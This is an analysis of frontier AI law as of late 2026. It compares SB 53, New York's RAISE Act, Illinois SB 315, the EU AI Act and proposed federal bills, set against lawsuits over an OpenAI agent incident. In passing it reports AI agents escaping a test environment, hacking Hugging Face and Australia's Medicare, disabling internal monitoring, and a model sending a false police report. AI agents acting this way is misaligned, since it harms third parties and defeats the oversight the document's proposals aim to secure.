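In August, 15 US states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware on the attack. State law enforcement was relying at least partly on the press for facts that OpenAI had no duty to report to it. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced.

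California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, serving his own subpoena on 30 September and suing OpenAI on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

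Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the state's unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. Bonta is also asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations, and these could cost the company far more.

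*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published and its new safeguards. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because Bonta used its own publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A competitor's lawyers might well conclude that their client should publish less. However, Bonta is suing over OpenAI's safeguards and what it told the public about them. If he is right, a few months of openness afterwards wouldn't excuse those failures.

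Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened its case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

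### How many incidents stay hidden?

The best evidence of under-reporting comes from California's complaint. According to Xinhua's report of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

That figure comes from the side that is suing, and OpenAI might not describe every case as a loss of control. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. But the public didn't know about them until a state official with the power to demand answers started asking.

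The count of 80 includes only what OpenAI found. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for nearly eight weeks and turned up in a review of old runs, so a company that never did such a review might never have known about it. The number of published cases depends on how many incidents happen, how many the company notices, and how many of those it publishes. When a company has published nothing, outsiders can't tell which of these is the reason.

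There is some reason to think other developers have had incidents too. METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. METR could document them because companies had given it access to private information, so a developer that refuses such access can keep a cleaner public record.

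This makes it unfair to rank companies by the number of incidents they disclose. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, searches its records, finds 80 incidents and publishes 27. A rival with as many incidents keeps poor records and publishes none. Larkfield gets bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rival can tell customers that it has never reported a breach.

Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, because the rival would have to report too. But a duty to report only known incidents would give companies a reason not to look for them. METR therefore wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the investigations. Systematic logging would have helped with the Medicare breach, where more than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded anything.

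METR's proposal still relies on developers to let investigators in. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, wanted OpenAI to give a neutral party the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies wouldn't agree, lawmakers should consider requiring this for incidents above a set level of severity. An investigator with those powers could have examined why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, a question that METR's agreement with the company excluded.

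## Which binding rules already apply to frontier developers?

Two sets of binding safety rules apply to frontier developers today: California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start to apply on 1 January 2027. The three state laws require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but they don't set a maximum level of risk for a model. The EU rules go further, because officials can test a model themselves and have it withdrawn. Neither California nor the European Commission has announced a fine under these rules so far.

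| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed covered above 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue test |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it |
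| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
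| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The template California wrote

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

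Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

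The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. A developer must define a threshold, for example, but can set it wherever it likes. The legislature deliberately left such decisions to the company. Legislators wrote in the law's preamble that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and that the problem was that some didn't report consistently or in enough detail.

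Some of the other duties are stricter. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that publishes a framework and ignores it therefore breaks the law even if nobody is hurt.

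A developer can still rewrite its framework at any time, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets a company weaken a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later, though a court might hold the company to the version that was public when it released the model.

Developers with less than $500 million in revenue that train a model above the computing threshold must also publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. But the law's section on penalties, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), mentions only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue could apparently hide an incident without risking a fine under SB 53.

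Under the law, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. The only category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

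Under that category, the July attack on Hugging Face is less clear-cut than KQED's reading of the law suggests. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, not whether its agents would deceive the company. To treat the attack as reportable, an official would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased, which would be difficult. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

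### New York's retreat from a stricter rule

New York nearly barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its legislature approved a bill with that ban in June 2025. The standard applied to the model itself, so a company could have failed it while fully following its own policy.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a version of California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes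 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable risk" is about as vague as Larkfield's "significant help", and a developer would have had to guess how a judge would interpret it. But courts decide every day whether a driver or a surgeon took an unreasonable risk, and their rulings would have gradually made the term less vague. California's approach avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on whether the risk was reasonable.

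The amended law is still stricter than California's in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it has happened, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, also gets broad power to write further rules, so New York could make its requirements more specific without passing another law. When Hochul signed the bill, her office said fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

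### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, now has more than $500 million in revenue and has to publish a framework under SB 53. Its lawyers write that a model is too dangerous in biology only if an untrained person, helped by the model alone, completes every step of making a biological weapon in a supervised trial. No responsible laboratory would run such a trial, so no model can be shown to cross the threshold. The framework also promises to "consider" hiring an outside tester each year, and it leaves the chief executive to decide what to do if a model does cross the threshold.

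Larkfield then keeps all these promises. It tests its next model, Osprey, on the harmless procedure it used for Heron. Nine of the 15 volunteers using Osprey succeed, compared with two of the 15 using a search engine. Nobody has made a weapon, so Osprey is below the threshold. Larkfield considers hiring a tester, decides against it, publishes a summary of the trial and releases Osprey. The attorney general could try to argue that the framework is too thin to comply with the law, but it covers all ten subjects.

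Its rival Tamarack has promised to hold back any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. In Tamarack's trial, successes rise from two in 15 to five in 15. Its managers think the increase could be due to chance, which is quite possible with groups this small, so they release the model. Tamarack's model is probably less dangerous than its rival's, but only Tamarack risks a fine.

This is a serious flaw in the design because it rewards companies for promising less or for keeping their more ambitious promises out of the legal document, as Anthropic does.

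SB 53 is still useful because it can be enforced. If it had applied when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and that limit had been part of its legal framework, xAI might have had to defend its explanation to the attorney general as well as to its critics. The law also makes it harder for a company to drop its framework altogether when it becomes inconvenient, as companies could before 2026. On the five tests, SB 53 does well on durability and gives someone outside the company the power to act on a broken promise, but it does almost nothing about the lack of a standard.

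### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual independent audits, a requirement that Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois called the first in the nation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year, starting in January 2028, to audit their compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied",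 explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

This gives auditors a legal right to some of what METR got at Anthropic by invitation. An auditor could compare a developer's private risk assessment with the public summary, and a developer that disliked the last report couldn't cancel the next visit. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it could hire a different one the following year.

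The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Outsiders would see less than the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy, although redactions need a justification such as trade secrets or security.

This is also only a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes its purpose as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". An honest auditor would therefore have to give Larkfield a good report. The auditor might recommend better compliance processes, but has no duty to judge whether the threshold for Osprey made sense.

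From January 2027, SB 315 also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and a fee. This falls short of licensing because the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the law gives the agency no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. New York has a similar requirement, and both states can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file (for New York, see Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026).

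### What the EU can do that the states can't

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Neither low revenue nor publishing the weights exempts a developer, whereas the voluntary American framework excludes open models.

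The developer of such a model must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model itself, so a developer can break them even while following its own policy.

The Act is brief about how to do all this. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

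Under the safety chapter, as under SB 53, each developer writes a framework and decides how much risk it will accept. But the Code requires every signatory to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. They must normally use independent evaluators, and they promise not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable. An initial incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

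The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In Larkfield's case, officials could ask for the data from the volunteer trial, test Osprey themselves and insist on better safeguards. Larkfield could not object that its own framework set a different threshold, because the duty to reduce the risk comes from the Act.

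The EU's fines can also be much larger than California's. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large.

The EU may enforce its rules less forcefully than its formal powers allow. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and expects to intensify them. Such talks can fix a problem faster than a legal case, but the public can't easily tell whether officials got what they asked for. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Models on the market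 before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare explained during negotiations on the amendment that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule, six days after the amendment did.

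### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done more than any other official to investigate a frontier developer. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But he has not announced any penalty under SB 53, including over the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes.

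Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November does little to change this. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law he is using covers business practices that break other laws, and he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But he wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and the only remedy SB 53 gives him against a company that breaks its framework is a fine.

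The case also shows that a legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee getting it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, OpenAI has in some respects cooperated less with him than with METR, which it invited in. OpenAI had an obvious reason to be more guarded with Bonta, who was considering whether to sue.

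Private groups can't enforce SB 53, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties. In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, used the unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now run xAI. They asked for a court order, not damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law generally must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for groups whose main concern is a danger to the public.

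In Europe, the AI Office has held technical dialogues, but the Commission has announced no fine, recall or formal finding against a frontier developer. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so this is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use them. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. A very low count would be hard to interpret, because the attacks that alarmed people in 2026 mostly fall outside the definition of an incident or close to its edge. The state's technology department is also due to recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

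### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant" state standards. Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

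A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state rules. California Attorney General Bonta formally opposed the commission's inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Legislation is a more certain route, because Congress can override state law, and it has several bills that would do so.

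So far the order hasn't deterred the states with frontier laws. New York finished its law three months after the order, and Illinois then passed a stricter one. Constitutional challenges have mostly targeted other statutes. xAI has sued over a California law on disclosing training data and over Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson describes in *xAI v. Bonta*. If xAI established that forced disclosure violates a developer's rights, other companies could try the same argument against SB 53. The argument would be weaker there, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks before they were required to.

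The practical argument against state laws is that companies have to comply with too many different ones. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead emphasises that the three frontier laws share a core template and that Illinois's law closely follows the others' definitions and thresholds.

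For frontier developers, the legal texts support the second description. One framework can satisfy all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The remaining differences, such as the registration fees and the Illinois audit, add little cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. All three states also let developers use an approved federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state one, if the federal government writes a suitable one.

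The complaint could become stronger, because New York's regulators may write rules that California doesn't share, and a fourth state could require a different kind of audit. It is already much stronger for AI laws in general, which differ widely on, for example, hiring and chatbots. There is also a democratic objection, which doesn't depend on cost. Illinois lawmakers estimated, according to Dougherty, that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, so three legislatures are effectively making rules for people in Texas and Ohio who can't vote them out. If the three states withdrew their rules now, however, those people would have no binding American rules of this kind.

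### Britain's reliance on agreement

The United Kingdom has no comparable law. UK AISI probably knows more about the behaviour of frontier models than any state official in California or Illinois, but it can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

The government has chosen to seek an international agreement first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British bill.

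This order is defensible because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and if a British law annoyed them, UK AISI might lose the early access it now gets for nothing. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, while no state law or EU regulation involves both governments. But the compact's themes closely resemble what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, and G20 agreements are usually non-binding. Unless countries then pass their own laws, UK AISI would still depend on each developer's permission.

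## What federal laws have been proposed, and would they be more stable?

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI, but Congress hasn't passed any of them. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would put the government's power over dangerous models on a firmer legal basis than an executive order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model, but would have to give reasons, keep to time limits and eventually defend the decision in court. However, the bill provides no money for this work and would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

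Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June.

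### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
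| AI spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties added | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate |

Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer of Juniper, has had $6 billion of revenue and spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It passes both financial tests for the top tier, so it has every duty in the table. A newer company, Fernhill, has had $40 million of revenue and spent $2 billion. Fernhill spent double the minimum for the middle tier, but it isn't in that tier because a developer must pass both tests and its revenue is too low.

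Fernhill would therefore need no safety framework, auditor or registration, even if its model is as capable as Juniper. It would have to publish a report when it deployed the model to outsiders. If it kept the model for its own research, it would not have to publish anything, though it would still have to report serious incidents to the government.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, credits the bill with fixing what it calls the "Ilya loophole" in the June draft, after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has a lot of capital and little to sell. The bottom tier has no revenue test, and $50 million is a tenth of the revenue threshold in the state laws. But the fix is only partial, because companies in the higher tiers must meet the revenue test as well as the spending test. Changing "both" to "either" in the middle tier's definition would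 cover Fernhill.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) avoids this by defining a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has built and tested the model.

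The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks would resemble California's, except that a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for them. Those requirements might disqualify the framework of Larkfield, the invented company whose threshold no model could be shown to cross. The Act's annual compliance audit would be almost the same as Illinois's.

Only the top tier's assessment covers whether a company's policy is good enough. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would need access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much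 as California does.

This standard is hard to apply. Say an IVO values Juniper's benefits at $20 billion and thinks the worst plausible accident would cost $500 billion. Juniper passes if the chance of that accident is 1 in 100, which makes the expected loss $5 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 20, which makes it $25 billion. Nobody knows how to tell those two probabilities apart for an accident that has never happened. The standard also permits more risk from a more useful model, even if its customers get the benefits and other people bear the risk.

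The bill doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that fails. After a bad report, Tamarack would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven days after that to judge whether the response was adequate. Tamarack would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill doesn't list ignoring a recommended correction among the offences that carry a penalty. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

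Incident reporting requirements would be much broader than California's. Any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Canary Institute interprets it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report to the government by about 29 May, three days after one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of the agent.

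The reports would be confidential, and developers would have no duty to tell the victim. Under the bill, the Commerce Department should have heard about the Medicare case by 15 August, but Australia might still not have been told until September. The department would also have little power to investigate what it was told. The Canary Institute notes in its analysis that the bill gives the department no subpoena power, and that a report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved, unless officials require more.

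Most violations would cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A framework published 30 days late could therefore cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue under the federal law.

### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could stop the company from training the model, using it internally or releasing it. A narrower order could, for instance, bar certain users or require a safeguard.

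Suppose the secretary wants to stop Juniper. Tamarack would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The rest of the process could go like this:

- **1 June:** The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately.
- **11 June:** Tamarack asks for a hearing on the last day it can.
- **11 July:** The secretary must have held the hearing and decided. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and Tamarack gets to see the information behind it.
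- **15 July:** The secretary issues a final order with written findings. Without one, the provisional order would lapse the next day.
- **13 October:** The final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Tamarack could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The secretary would have to publish final orders, send every order to Congress within three days, and lift an order once Tamarack met the order's conditions. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

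These protections are much stronger than the ones Anthropic had in June. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order, so Juniper could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the secretary had good reason for it.

The word "imminent" also restricts emergency orders less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary could then act on a much wider range of models than the phrase "emergency order" suggests. A judge might well read the definition more narrowly, and Congress could settle the matter by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

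Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The Commerce Department might still avoid this limit by imposing an export control like June's and citing foreign military intelligence as the reason.

### The rival proposals

In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that address three of its weaknesses. Federal law would set a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter rules. The government would assign evaluators to developers instead of letting them choose their own. Officials could also issue corrective orders. These orders would matter most when a model fails its assessment but doesn't pose an emergency, because the July text lets the developer disagree and carry on.

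Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the draft. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws.

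Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it, but they hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Four days later, Stan noted that nobody had published the bill's text.

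On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections, and Celeste Maloy, the one Republican sponsor, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the bill's text.

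An older bill, proposed in 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have made testing by the Department of Energy a condition of release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill, which covered developers whose systems exceeded a computing threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the company's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the government would have power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.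 None of the other proposals has a comparable speed limit.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework earlier in the year. It would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory but wouldn't let CAISI block a release, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute warned that the plan depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that didn't yet exist. In September OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never before supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

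On the five tests, the proposals compare roughly like this:

| Proposal | Standard | Independent assessor | Access | Power to act | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, for the top tier | Licensed, but the developer chooses and pays | Broad for the top tier | Emergency orders; fines for breaking procedures | Statute, with no funding |
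| Trahan's revisions | As in the July text, unless she changes it | Assigned by government | As in the July text, unless she changes it | Corrective orders as well | Statute, with state laws alongside it |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | In dispute | Undecided | Government can block a release | Statute; overrides state laws |
| SAFE AI outline | Awaits bill text | Outside reviewer | Awaits bill text | Fines and emergency powers | Statute, with state laws alongside it |
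| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and speed limits, without final terms | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Potentially deep | Government can block risky training | Principles for a bill |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Evaluation methods still to come | CAISI | Compulsory evaluation | No power to block a release | Principles for a bill |

The Senate draft would give the government the most direct power over a release, but the effectiveness of a power to block "unsafe" models would depend on how well the law defines "unsafe". A duty of care has a useful precedent in ordinary negligence law, where courts decide after an accident whether someone was careful enough. It would work less well before a release, when the government has to predict what a model will do.

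No public proposal includes anything like Tamarack's promise to hold back a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. Legislators have some reason not to put such a number into law, since it could be out of date within a year. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to regulations and to the IVOs' own methods. King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, regards this as one of the act's main strengths, arguing in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that rules on advanced AI have to stay flexible as capabilities and best practices change.

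### What would make a federal law last

A president can quickly revoke an executive order, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature. That stability is the main advantage of any of these bills over the June 2026 order. A law could still fail to work as intended, because an administration can leave an office empty or decline to enforce the rules.

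The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed under an executive order. According to the Canary Institute's analysis, the government dissolved it by memo in January 2025, halfway through an inquiry into the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which was established by statute, has lasted about 60 years under presidents of both parties. This is only one pair of agencies, and plane crashes are less politically awkward than failures of government cybersecurity, but the government could not have closed the transportation board by memo because its existence is written into law.

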